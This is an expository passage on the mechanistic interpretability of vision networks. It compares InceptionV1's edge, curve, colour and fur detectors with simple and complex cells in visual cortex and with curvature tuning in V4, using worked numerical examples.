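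The designers of InceptionV1 put in the max pooling, but training produced the weights that join filters of opposite polarity. Training could have produced different weights. Mallat and colleagues prove that a later layer can also combine rectified responses at different phases to become arbitrarily selective for phase, although the resulting unit still responds identically to a pattern and its negative. Shang and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which makes every first-layer unit respond identically to both polarities. They concluded that discarding polarity this early does not give state-of-the-art results on large-scale image recognition. Keeping the simple filters and building tolerant units from them leaves both polarity-specific and polarity-tolerant responses available.

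### The energy model and real complex cells

The standard mathematical description of a complex cell is the energy model. Adelson and Bergen, in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (1985), proposed a model of this form for human motion perception. It takes two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, called a quadrature pair, then squares their outputs and adds them. For the striped pattern, the result is

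cos² *φ* + sin² *φ* = 1,

which is completely flat. There are only two filters because squaring removes the sign, so one squared filter does the work of a rectified filter and its negative. As Lian, Almasi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, explain, the energy model is therefore equivalent to one complex cell that receives input from four simple cells.

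This is the 1962 wiring proposal with a particular choice of simple cells. Hubel and Wiesel described simple cells with staggered positions rather than phases, but the two are nearly equivalent for a striped pattern, where a shift of half a wavelength has the same effect as swapping light and dark. For a single edge, the shift and the swap are different changes, and the opposite filters provide tolerance to the swap.

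Quaia and Krauzlis model a complex cell by summing four rectified Gabor filters, with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, without squaring their outputs, as in the worked example. They consider this more biologically realistic than squaring. Complex Gabor units in InceptionV1 are also closer to this version, since they add rectified responses without squaring them.

Real complex cells are less uniform than either model. Lian and colleagues point to recordings from cats in which the firing of many complex cells varies considerably with phase, so the energy model fits only a subset of them. A network unit whose response varies with phase could therefore still resemble a real complex cell. According to *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex*, the quadrature pair is probably a compact description of a much larger pool of similarly oriented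 filters at many phases or positions, rather than two actual inputs.

A good description of a cell's responses does not establish its wiring. Lian and colleagues describe two rivals to the hierarchy. In parallel models, simple and complex cells receive input from the thalamus by separate routes. Some complex cells do receive thalamic input, but several studies found that most do not. Recurrent models give the main role to connections between cortical cells, which supply most of those cells' input. In InceptionV1, the weights are visible and conv2d1 receives input only from the layer before it, so the 1962 scheme is in this sense better established for the network than for the cat.

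Lian and colleagues also ask how a complex cell gets the right inputs. In cats and monkeys, cells of similar orientation lie close together, so a complex cell could collect input from its neighbours. Mice and rats have complex cells but lack this orderly map, which suggests that some learning rule must select each cell's inputs. A convolutional network also lacks such a map, since the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary.

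In their own model, the complex cells learned from a two-minute natural video. The model averaged simple cells' responses over several consecutive frames, so cells that detected the same moving edge one after another appeared active together, and the learning rule strengthened their connections to the same complex cell. This produced a range of complex cells similar to those in recordings. InceptionV1, by contrast, learned similar units from labelled still photographs.

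### Edge filters without a classifier

The match between conv2d0 and simple cells is not strong evidence of a shared design, because edge filters are easy to obtain in other ways. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), obtained them from natural images without labels, later layers or a classification task.

Sparse coding describes a small image patch *x* as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned dictionary, using as few patterns as possible. If *Φ* is the dictionary and *z* is the list of weights, the method minimises

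*E* = ½‖*x* − *Φz*‖² + *s* Σ|*z*ᵢ|.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second penalises activity, and *s* sets the strength of that penalty. The computer finds the best *z* for each patch, adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, and repeats this over many patches. The patterns become localised, oriented and selective for a range of stripe widths, as simple cells are. An intuitive reason is that natural images contain many contours, and one oriented pattern can represent a piece of contour that would otherwise need several patterns.

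A second paper by Olshausen and Field (1996) shows that principal component analysis, which compresses images by finding the patterns that capture the most variation across patches, does not yield a full set of filters like those of simple cells. Getting such filters therefore depends on the penalty on activity as well as on the images.

Later models have learned the same filters in other ways. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, trained a sparse-coding model to remove noise from greyscale natural scenes, and it again learned a dictionary of Gabor-like patterns. The model also learned connections that reinforce pairs of patterns lying along a common line, which helps it recover broken contours. V1 has similar sideways connections, but InceptionV1 has none. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual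 systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that transformers trained on simulated prenatal input developed a representation of line orientation, which was especially clear in their early layers and absent from untrained copies.

The structure of images, together with a pressure to represent it usefully, explains the edge filters in a classifier's first layer better than anything specific to the Hubel–Wiesel hierarchy does. These filters therefore give little reason to expect later layers to resemble the cortex too.

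Oriented filters do not always appear in the first layer. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 under four learning rules. Their first layers contained patches of opposed colours instead of oriented stripes. On a measure of how sharply a filter favours one stripe width and orientation, filters trained with backpropagation scored 1.99 and random filters scored 1.73, a small difference given that scores within each network varied by about 0.5. The paper attributes the colour patches to the training images, which are only 32 pixels wide.

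A network whose filters look right may still not be a good model of V1. In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (2026), Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli used several models to predict the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images of textures and matched noise. A hand-built bank of filters with four orientations and five scales, followed by simple-cell and complex-cell operations, did substantially better than any of the trained networks. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels did only modestly better than one with random weights. This gap was small partly because the method fits each neuron with a weighted combination of many model units, and even random units can be useful in large numbers. When Yerxa and colleagues allowed only a few units per neuron, the trained network's advantage grew.

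### Newer networks

Recent convolutional networks still have Gabor-like first-layer filters, but the mix of filter types depends on the training. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts all 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34, a widely used classifier, into types, one of which is Gabor-like edge detectors. In the ordinary network, the average correlation between a filter's red, green and blue weights was 0.549. It was 0.747 in a version trained only to imitate another network's graded outputs, so that version's filters responded more to brightness and less to colour. In a version trained on both the graded outputs and the ordinary labels, the correlation was 0.544.

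Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and apply the same filters to each patch before any further processing. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström et al. (2025) displayed the main patterns in these filters for two training methods, DINOv2, which uses no labels, and DeiT III, which uses them. The two sets look qualitatively different. This comparison is only visual, but it suggests that transformers may not share a standard first layer.

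ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, raises a different problem for the idea that edges come first. It splits each convolution into two steps. A 7×7 "depthwise" filter detects a spatial pattern within a single channel, and a 1×1 step then mixes the channels. Earlier work had sorted millions of these depthwise filters into a few types that recur at every depth, and reduced them to a set of eight. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) shows that simple formulas describe all eight well. Six respond to a change from one side to the other, as an edge detector does; one blurs and one sharpens. A reduced ConvNeXt restricted to the eight idealised filters classified ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as one that learned its own.

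Edge-detecting filters also appear after the first stage. A deeper filter works on the output of another unit, so it finds the border of whatever that unit detects. If the unit responds to fur, the filter marks where the fur begins or ends. The network can apply the same spatial operation at every stage, to increasingly complex features.

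## Curve detectors: from lines to curves

The third expectation, that complex features are combinations of simpler ones, is most likely to be confirmed for curves. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and the units that detect them are close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. If the expectation failed for curves, it would be unlikely to hold for more complex features such as dogs' heads.

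The mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 has ten curve units. The circuits researchers expected to understand them in a week but spent months on them, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, considers them probably the best-characterised units in the network. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. The receptive field in mixed3b is at most 91 pixels wide, and an arc of that radius spanning it covers about 100 degrees, so these units detect pieces of circles. A curve's orientation is the direction in which it bulges, so an arch and a bowl are 180 degrees apart. Curve orientations therefore span the full 360 degrees, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

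### What one unit responds to

The most detailed work concerns unit 379. Before the ReLU, its value averages about −200 over ImageNet photographs and is positive for only 11% of them. Positive values become exponentially less frequent as they increase, so strong responses are very rare. The researchers sampled photographs from every part of the unit's range.

| Value before the ReLU | What the photographs typically contain |
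|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the unit's synthesised image |
| Weakly positive | Flawed curves, too flat or somewhat off the preferred orientation |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs at all, or curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Zimmermann and colleagues later found that people could not reliably predict a unit's response away from the extremes. But across unit 379's whole range, the less a photograph resembles the preferred curve, the lower the unit's response.

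Many of the photographs that excite the unit most show clocks, so it might be a clock detector. The researchers checked this using attribution, which traces where the excitation came from. Before the ReLU, the unit's value is a weighted sum of outputs from mixed3a, so each mixed3a unit's contribution at each position is its output multiplied by the weight. They then synthesised an image to excite the contributing units, and it showed curves.

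Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation, and no curve. The sample contained the same number of photographs from each band of response, so that it included enough of the rare strong responses. The groups separated cleanly by response, but the unit also responded to many photographs that Cammarata had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. Attribution images showed faint curves in many of these, and the researchers suggested that the unit was better than a person at spotting them. That conclusion is weaker than the others, because the attribution images were synthesised to excite the contributing mixed3a units. Many of those units detect small curves, so the images will tend to contain curves whatever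 was in the photograph.

### Why expected value, and is it fair?

The hand labels look much less impressive when each level of response counts according to how often it occurs. Strong responses are so rare that they disappear from the plot, and most of the photographs labelled as curves fall where the unit responds weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore used each level's contribution to the unit's expected value, which is its average output:

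average output = Σ *a* · *p*(*a*),

where *a* is a level of output and *p*(*a*) is how often it occurs. Suppose a unit gives an output of 0 at 890 positions out of 1,000, an output of 1 at 100 and an output of 20 at 10. The strong responses make up 9% of the occasions on which it responds, but they supply 200 of the total output of 300, or 67%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

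The choice is reasonable for judging the unit's influence on the network, because a later unit receives the output multiplied by a weight. A response of 20 therefore affects the later unit twenty times as much as a response of 1, and a zero adds nothing. Strong responses matter even more where a pooling step keeps only the largest value.

But the measure cannot show how many curves the unit misses, because a missed curve adds nothing to the total and so never lowers the score. The researchers did not estimate misses because clear curves were so rare that labelling errors would dominate the estimate. The other 45% of the output came from photographs outside the two curve groups, which the researchers attributed to labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. This may be right, but the labels come from one person and cover one unit. The 55% is decent evidence that strong output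 usually means a curve, but almost no evidence that the unit responds strongly to most curves.

### Drawn curves and angles

Drawings avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows what is in them. When the researchers varied the orientation and radius of drawn curves, the most effective drawings activated curve units up to 24 standard deviations above their average over the ImageNet photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and even a straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations.

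This suggested that any contour with roughly the right orientation might activate a unit, so the researchers tried sharp angles. A unit responded somewhat when either arm of the angle lay along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both arms did. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same geometrical reason for expecting corners to partly activate arc detectors in AlexNet, since a corner is tangent to the matching arc at its end points. When the circuits researchers rounded the angle off in steps, the strongest response rose at each step. The units therefore respond according to how closely a contour resembles a particular curve, and corners and edges resemble it poorly.

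Olah and colleagues found curve units in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, including InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests for curve features in vision transformers, using drawings with a curve in every image patch. It plots a feature's highest response at each angle across all the drawings, which shows the feature's preferred direction but not how much its response varies between drawings at the same angle.

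### Building a large curve from small ones

Curve units occur in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1, and they change on the way up.

| Layer | What the curve units detect | Response to the opposite orientation |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Small curves, often several nested inside one another; edges with short lines sticking out | Weak |
| mixed3a | Single curves | Weak |
| mixed3b | Single curves, with a radius of about 60 pixels | None |
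| mixed4a | Curves of particular objects, such as the rims of cups and pans | Secondary responses in at least one unit |

Gabor units in the first two layers feed units in conv2d2 that detect lines and small curves, and these feed the curve units of mixed3a. The curve units of mixed3b get most of their input from the line and curve units of mixed3a. The nested curves in conv2d2 probably explain why later units respond to curves of so many radii.

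The connection from a mixed3a curve unit to a mixed3b unit of the same orientation is a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in this grid form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. A small curve along the arc adds to the response, and one off the arc adds nothing or subtracts. They call the small curves "tangent curves" because each touches the large one and runs in the same direction at that point. If the mixed3a unit is tuned to a slightly different orientation, its weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where its own curve fits better. Line units connect in a similar way, with positive weights where the line matches the curve's tangent.

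A simplified grid shows why the arrangement matters. Five of its 25 positions lie on the arc and have a weight of 1 each, and the other twenty have a weight of −0.25 each.

- If small curves lie at the five positions on the arc, the sum is 5.
- If five small curves lie elsewhere, the sum is −1.25, and the ReLU turns it into 0.
- If a texture fills all 25 positions with small curves, the sum is 5 − 5 = 0.

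The unit responds only in the first case, although all three images contain the small curves it needs. This matches the third expectation exactly, since the response depends on where the parts are as well as which parts are present.

Inhibition removes the weak response to the opposite orientation. At their midpoints, an arch and a bowl both contain a short horizontal line, which is probably why each early curve unit responds slightly to the other shape. Suppose an early arch unit gives 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a bowl, and an early bowl unit does the reverse. If the later arch unit has a weight of +1 from the early arch unit and −1 from the early bowl unit, its input is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for an arch and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for a bowl. The ReLU turns the negative value into zero. In the real network, early curve units of the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit at every point along the arc.

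The expectation therefore holds, but the usual summary of "edges, then curves" leaves out much of the process. The main inputs to a mixed3b curve unit include units that already detect curves. Between conv2d2 and mixed3b, the network gains more in size, tolerance of different radii and resistance to false responses than in complexity. The 1962 wiring proposal has no counterpart to the inhibition between opposite orientations that reduces these false responses.

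### One circuit in ten orientations

The weights behind the ten curve units are approximately rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, borrow the mathematical term "equivariance" for this. A function *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*),

so that transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then transforming the output. Here *x* is an image, *f*(*x*) is the list of ten responses at one position, and *g* is a rotation. If the ten units were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart. An image that produced the responses 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 would then produce 0, 0, 3, 9, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 after a turn of 36 degrees. The numbers stay the same and move along by one unit.

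For this to happen, the weight between an early unit *a* and a later unit *b* must depend only on how the two are oriented relative to each other:

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)),

where *T* turns both units, and the grid of weights between them, by the same angle. Olah and colleagues show this for four curve units 90 degrees apart. Each gets excitation from the early unit of its own orientation and inhibition from the opposite one, and the arc of weights turns with it. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example shows the pattern at its clearest. The other units follow it less exactly.

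A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position by design, but InceptionV1 learned during training to repeat its curve detectors' weights at different angles, presumably because curves of every orientation occur in photographs and are useful in much the same way.

Later units can also combine curves of every orientation. A circle unit combines them with each curve on its own side of the circle, so its response hardly changes when the image rotates. The network repeats this arrangement at several sizes. Small curves in conv2d2 form small circles in mixed3a, and large curves in mixed3b form large circles in mixed4a.

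To check their interpretation, Olah and colleagues trained a network roughly similar to InceptionV1 in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. If curve units are naturally a rotated family, this network should learn them too, and it did. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but this hardly matters for which features it would learn.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It proves that if a network's function is equivariant, some choice of weights produces the same function with every layer equivariant. The proof requires the function to determine the weights in a suitable sense, which mathematicians have proved for many kinds of network but not all. The theorem fits InceptionV1 only loosely, because photographs have a right way up and a classifier need not treat an upside-down dog like an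 upright one. A mirrored dog, however, is as common as the original. Consistent with this, rotated families become less prominent in the middle layers, while mirrored pairs become common.

### The hand-written copy

The researchers also rebuilt the circuit with weights they set themselves. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a "clean room" reimplementation of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. A small Python program set the roughly 50,000 weights. Equivariance keeps the program short, since one rule can place the weights along an arc for one orientation and then rotate the result for the others.

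*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh, Carter et al., 2021) compared hand-built curve detectors with the learned ones they copied, using drawn curves. The hand-built units' responses approximated those of the learned units across a range of radii and orientations. This is the strongest piece of evidence that the circuit works as described.

The comparison used clean drawings, however, and the hand-written copy is less robust to colour and texture than the original network. Finding curves in photographs of fur, glass and shadow is the difficult part, and programmers had struggled with it for decades before networks learned to do it. Cammarata traced the circuit and found that the original network's shape units draw on texture and colour units that become more sophisticated from layer to layer. The hand-written weights therefore explain how the network assembles the geometry of a curve, but they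 explain much less of how it recognises one in a cluttered scene.

### Curvature in the visual cortex

Physiologists after Hubel and Wiesel found sensitivity to curves further along the visual pathway, in V4. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) tested 109 macaque cells with 366 closed shapes made by joining convex and concave pieces of boundary. According to the summary in *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations*, every cell responded to very different shapes, and no single type of whole shape could account for any cell's responses. For most cells, the effective shapes had a similar piece of boundary in one place, such as a sharp point on the left. Pasupathy and Connor had selected cells that already seemed sensitive to complex shapes, so the results do not show how common this tuning is in V4.

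The V4 cells resemble the mixed3b units, which also respond to a piece of contour whatever the rest of the object looks like. But the V4 cells distinguish a bulge from a dent, and their responses depend on where the boundary lies relative to the object's centre. A mixed3b unit, by contrast, responds much the same whether or not a shape is filled, so it presumably responds both to the top of a ball and to an arched notch in a wall.

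*Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* reports that cells that prefer curves also occur in V1 and V2, but that they cluster only from V4 onwards. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* reports that awake macaques have separate clusters for curves and corners, which differ mainly in smoothness. InceptionV1 similarly has some corner units as well as curve units. Its curve units are also loosely clustered, in that they are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. In Gorton's analysis of the whole layer, the features most confined to that branch, by up to about 80%, tended to be curve detectors.

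How V4 cells acquire their tuning is less clear. HMAX goes directly from oriented edges to shapes, and *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* argues that this oversimplifies the biology. Its model adds an intermediate step that detects which way a contour bends. The model's median correlation with V4 responses to held-out shapes was 0.60, slightly higher than HMAX's 0.57. The stronger argument against HMAX is that its units ignore a shape's position within the receptive field, while V4 cells are sensitive to it. The early curve units of InceptionV1 are the same kind of intermediate step, but the network learned them in training.

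### The same shapes shown to AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, made the comparison directly by treating AlexNet as if it were an animal. They presented 362 of the shapes, white on black, and recorded the responses of 22,096 units. Then they fitted each unit with the formula that describes V4 cells. For a piece of boundary with curvature *c* at angle *a* around the shape's centre, the predicted response is

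*R* = *k* exp(−(*c* − *c*₀)² / 2*s*²) exp(−(*a* − *a*₀)² / 2*t*²),

where *c*₀ and *a*₀ are the preferred curvature and angle, *s* and *t* set how quickly the response falls off on either side, and *k* is its overall strength. Many units fitted about as well as V4 cells do. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14% of units reached a correlation of 0.5 with the formula, and none matched the best units of the trained network, so architecture alone does not produce the tuning.

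A good fit was not enough to show that a unit detects curvature. Unit 113 in the second layer had a correlation of 0.78 and appeared to respond most strongly to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum overall, but its ranking of the shapes was unrelated to the earlier one. Tests with photographs showed that the unit detects lines of one orientation. When the shapes were centred, those with a point at the upper left happened to have a long line in the right place. Any curvature test that uses only one position can mislead in the same way.

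V4 cells largely keep their preferences when a shape moves. Only AlexNet's last four layers had a median tolerance close to or above V4's. Comparing AlexNet with its untrained copy also tests the second expectation, that pooling produces tolerance. The copy had the same max pooling, but its units in the fully connected layers rarely reached the median tolerance of the trained ones. Fixed pooling is therefore not enough for this kind of tolerance, and much of it must come from the learned weights.

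The best candidates for V4-like units were in the third to fifth layers. Photographs confirmed that several of these units respond to the boundaries of objects. One responded to the lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. In the final layer, the most V4-like units responded more than eight times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best plain shape, so boundary shape can be only part of what they detect. Pospisil and colleagues point out that the same might be true of V4 cells, since physiologists have had time to test them with only a limited range of stimuli.

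Finally, they looked for the AlexNet unit that best predicted each of the 109 V4 cells. The formula predicted 56 cells better and the best unit predicted the other 53 better, but few of the differences were significant. Matching a formula that has five adjustable numbers is a modest result when there are 22,096 units to choose from. But unlike the formula, a unit can take any photograph as input, so physiologists can use it to choose new stimuli for real cells.

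### Where the units do not fit the picture

A barely perceptible change to a drawn curve can move a curve unit's response by several standard deviations. On a plot of response against orientation and radius, the region where the unit responds breaks up into thin wisps. The Gabor units of conv2d1 show the same sensitivity, so the curve units may partly inherit it. A smooth tuning curve can hide these jumps, and the hierarchical picture does not predict them.

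The ten units also cover orientations unevenly. Their tuning curves leave two large gaps for curves that bulge upwards and smaller gaps for curves that bulge downwards. "Double curve" units, which each respond to two very different orientations, help to fill these gaps. Gorton found that combinations of units act as further curve detectors in the gaps.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that all the curve units draw on one continuous representation of orientation. Their method describes a layer's activity with small groups of directions rather than single ones, and one group stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's activity traced a closed loop. They split this loop into components that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18%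 and 12% of the variation. The second component repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for an arch and a bowl, and a unit that draws on it will respond to both.

This changes the account of the gaps, because the network can represent an orientation that no single unit prefers. It conflicts less with the older description than it may seem to, because the activations of ten units with broad, overlapping tuning curves will also trace a loop as a curve rotates, and the slowest-varying components will dominate that loop. The circuit of tangent curves and inhibition still explains how the network computes the representation, but the number ten may have no significance.

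Curve detectors also prefer short lines at right angles to the curve, an odd property that the circuits researchers call combing because the lines look like the teeth of a comb. It appears in curve units from many models, including ones trained to recognise places instead of objects, and in line units too. The researchers list several explanations and favour none. Many curved objects have such lines, including spoked wheels and the rims of clocks. The preference might help later units detect fur, or perpendicular lines might simply contrast more strongly with the curve than a plain background does. It could also be a side effect of how the units are connected, since perpendicular lines already inhibit edge units in conv2d1, which may be a simple way for the network to check that a line is not part of a repeating texture. When neuroscientists synthesised images to excite a cell in macaque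 V4, one of the most effective showed a similar pattern, a round shape with lines sticking outwards.

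## What else the early layers contain: colour, texture and fur

The ten curve units make up only 2% of mixed3b. To find out what the other units do, the circuits researchers sorted all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. They spent months on some units and a few minutes on many others. The table lists the main families.

| Layer | Edges, lines and curves | Colour, texture and other families |
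|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 (64 units) | Gabor filters | Colour contrast |
| conv2d1 (64) | Gabor and complex Gabor units | Colour contrast, single colours, several colours, coarse patterns, hatching |
| conv2d2 (192) | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners | Colour contrast, colour centre-surround, fine and coarse textures |
| mixed3a (256) | Lines, curves, small circles, triangles | Black-and-white versus colour (9 units, 4%), colour centre-surround, beginnings of fur |
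| mixed3b (480) | Curves, circles, spirals and related shapes (30 units, 6%) | Colour centre-surround, fur, object boundaries, eyes, early heads |

Gabor and colour-contrast units together make up 85% of conv2d0, according to *Distill*, Dynamically Typed's commentary on the survey. The counts for the two mixed layers come from *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021).

The progression from edges to curves therefore describes only part of what the early layers detect, and that part gets smaller with depth. Line units make up about a quarter of conv2d2, while all curve-related units make up about a sixteenth of mixed3b. The second figure understates the role of shape, because mixed3b also has units that detect the boundaries of objects. Unit counts are also a poor guide to influence, since some units affect later layers much more than others.

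### Black and white as the absence of colour

In the first three layers, colour-contrast units compare one hue with another. From mixed3a on, other units compare a colour with the absence of colour. These units depend on detecting black and white, which the network does almost entirely by inhibition. Nearly all the large weights into its black-and-white detector are negative and come from units that respond to colour.

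In simplified form, the detector's output is

max(0, *b* − *w*₁*c*₁ − *w*₂*c*₂ − …),

where each *c* is the response of a colour unit, each *w* is the strength of its inhibition, and *b* is a constant that the network learns. The colour units' responses can't be negative, so the detector can respond only if *b* is above zero. Suppose *b* is 1 and every *w* is 2. A grey patch excites no colour unit, and the output is 1. If a single colour unit responds at 0.6, the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the ReLU turns it into zero.

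Any one colour is enough to silence the black-and-white detector, just as any one simple cell is enough to drive a complex cell in the 1962 wiring proposal. The complex cell computes an OR, responding to an edge in any of several positions, whereas the detector computes the negation of an OR, responding only when none of several colours is present. The proposal has no equivalent of a feature defined by the absence of something.

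Olah and colleagues found that the network next combines black-and-white and colour signals into units that respond to colour on one side and its absence on the other, in various orientations. Later units combine these to detect a colourless centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse. They suggest that such units could also help the network recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. A later unit does respond to black-and-white portraits.

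### How colour feeds into shape

Colour units also help the network find lines. Horizontal colour contrasts of every hue excite a unit that detects horizontal lines, and vertical ones inhibit it. The unit therefore responds more strongly when the colour changes across the line, whatever the two colours are. This fits the third expectation, that complex features are combinations of simpler ones, but the usual summary leaves out half of the simpler ones.

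In another circuit, green–purple contrast units of different orientations combine into centre-surround units, which respond to green surrounded by purple or vice versa. This reverses the order in the 1962 proposal, where cells with round fields combine to form oriented cells.

Colour centre-surround units keep appearing until the seventh or eighth layer, so mixed3b contains them alongside crude detectors for very small heads. Complexity does not rise evenly with depth, probably because each layer of InceptionV1 receives input only from the layer before it. For a late layer to use information about a patch of colour, every layer in between has to pass it on.

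In a circuit that Olah and colleagues chose for its simplicity, each later centre-surround unit detects the same kind of thing as an earlier unit but is more selective about hue. The earlier unit for the same hue excites it, and units for slightly different hues inhibit it. Very different hues have almost no effect, because earlier layers have already separated them.

### Texture and fur

Texture units are less sensitive to position than shape units. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, studied this difference in VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. For each unit, they synthesised a set of images that all excited it strongly but differed from one another as much as possible. One unit in the layer conv3_1 responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the position or orientation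 of the grid lines. Another responded to a circular shape in many sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

They then synthesised an image twice the size of the receptive field and optimised it so that every window cut from it would excite the unit. This worked for texture units, which respond to any piece of a suitable texture, but not for shape units, which respond only to particular features in particular places. The two example units are the extremes of a range, and many units fall between them.

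All 256 units in conv3_1 tolerated more variation than units in a copy of the network with random weights, so this tolerance is mostly learned. It resembles the complex cell's tolerance of small shifts, though it is much greater. But a unit that responds the same wherever the lines of a grid fall loses information that a shape detector would need. In the hierarchical picture, pooling is a step towards recognising shapes anywhere, but it can just as well produce a detector for surfaces.

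InceptionV1 has a more elaborate kind of texture unit in mixed3b, the oriented fur detector, which responds to fur that parts in a certain direction, as hair does on a person's head. These detectors get their input from simpler fur units in mixed3a, and the weights arrange these so that the strands converge. They come in rotated versions, as curve detectors do. They are again built as the third expectation describes, with the positions of the parts as important as the parts themselves, but here the parts are patches of fur. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list fur, along with eyes, snout and tongue, as an ingredient of the network's later dog-head detectors.

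The circuits researchers think these fur detectors are probably quite specific to ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog. That is plausible, since representing coats in detail helps a network a lot in telling a terrier from a spaniel, but their evidence does not test it. Oriented fur detectors also appeared in the network that Olah and colleagues trained with forced rotated copies, but that network learned from ImageNet too, so it shows only that the detectors survive a change of architecture. To show that they depend on the dogs, researchers would have to train the same architecture on photographs without animals and check whether the detectors still form.

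### Triangle detectors and misleading names

Some units in mixed3a respond to triangles. They get their input from line units in conv2d2, including ones that detect a line displaced to one side, so they look like a clear example of shapes built from lines. But the circuits researchers found few signs that later layers use them to detect triangles in particular. Later units often use them as detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to find convex boundaries.

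An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit outputs 2 for a complete triangle and 1 for any two of its sides. Among 1,000 patches of photographs, one contains a triangle and 50 contain two suitable edges. The triangle contributes 2 to the unit's total output and the pairs of edges contribute 50. Feature visualization would still produce a triangle, because a triangle activates the unit most strongly. But "triangle detector" would be a bad description of the unit's role in the network, since nearly all the output it passes to the next layer comes from pairs of edges.

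Automatic naming has similar problems. Network Dissection, a method from MT CSAIL, measures how well the areas where a unit responds match regions that people have labelled in photographs. The score is the area where the two overlap, divided by the total area they cover. In the first layer of another network, 13 of 96 units reached the low cut-off of 0.04. Six matched a colour, six matched a texture, and one matched "sky". A first-layer filter works directly on pixels and can hardly recognise the sky, so this one presumably responds to something simple that skies often contain.

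The circuits researchers noticed the same thing with this kind of labelling in mixed3b. Units they considered curve or boundary detectors weakly matched objects, which such an early layer is unlikely to recognise. Unit 372 best matched a cat, but it appears to detect whiskers that point left.

### Are the families real?

The survey's own families deserve some of the same suspicion. The circuits researchers believe that some are real, but call many others "categories of convenience" or say they have little confidence in them. They also leave many units in mixed3b unsorted. Some of these seem to be developing into detectors for parts of animals but still respond to many other things. Gorton re-expressed the activity of the same five layers as combinations of features and found that some units with mixed responses separate into simpler components. A unit that is hard to classify may therefore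 carry parts of several features that would be easy to classify.

The properties that define the families in the first two layers have independent support. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) used the hand-sorted families to predict which properties should distinguish the units within them. For conv2d0, these were the width, angle and phase of the stripes and four pairs of contrasting colours. Independent component analysis, a statistical method that separates mixed signals, recovered all the predicted properties in both layers. But the researchers identified each component by looking at its visualization, and made no predictions for the unsorted units.

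Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tested the families in mixed3b without using the hand-made labels. The method shows the network each photograph in 32 versions, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. It then learns a dictionary of features that predicts the layer's responses to all 32 versions from its response to the original. The similarity of two features *i* and *j* is

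*S*ᵢⱼ = max_g cos(*f*ᵢ, *g*(*f*ⱼ)),

where *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ are the features' entries in the dictionary and *g* is any of the 32 rotations and reflections. Two curve features that differ only in orientation therefore count as the same.

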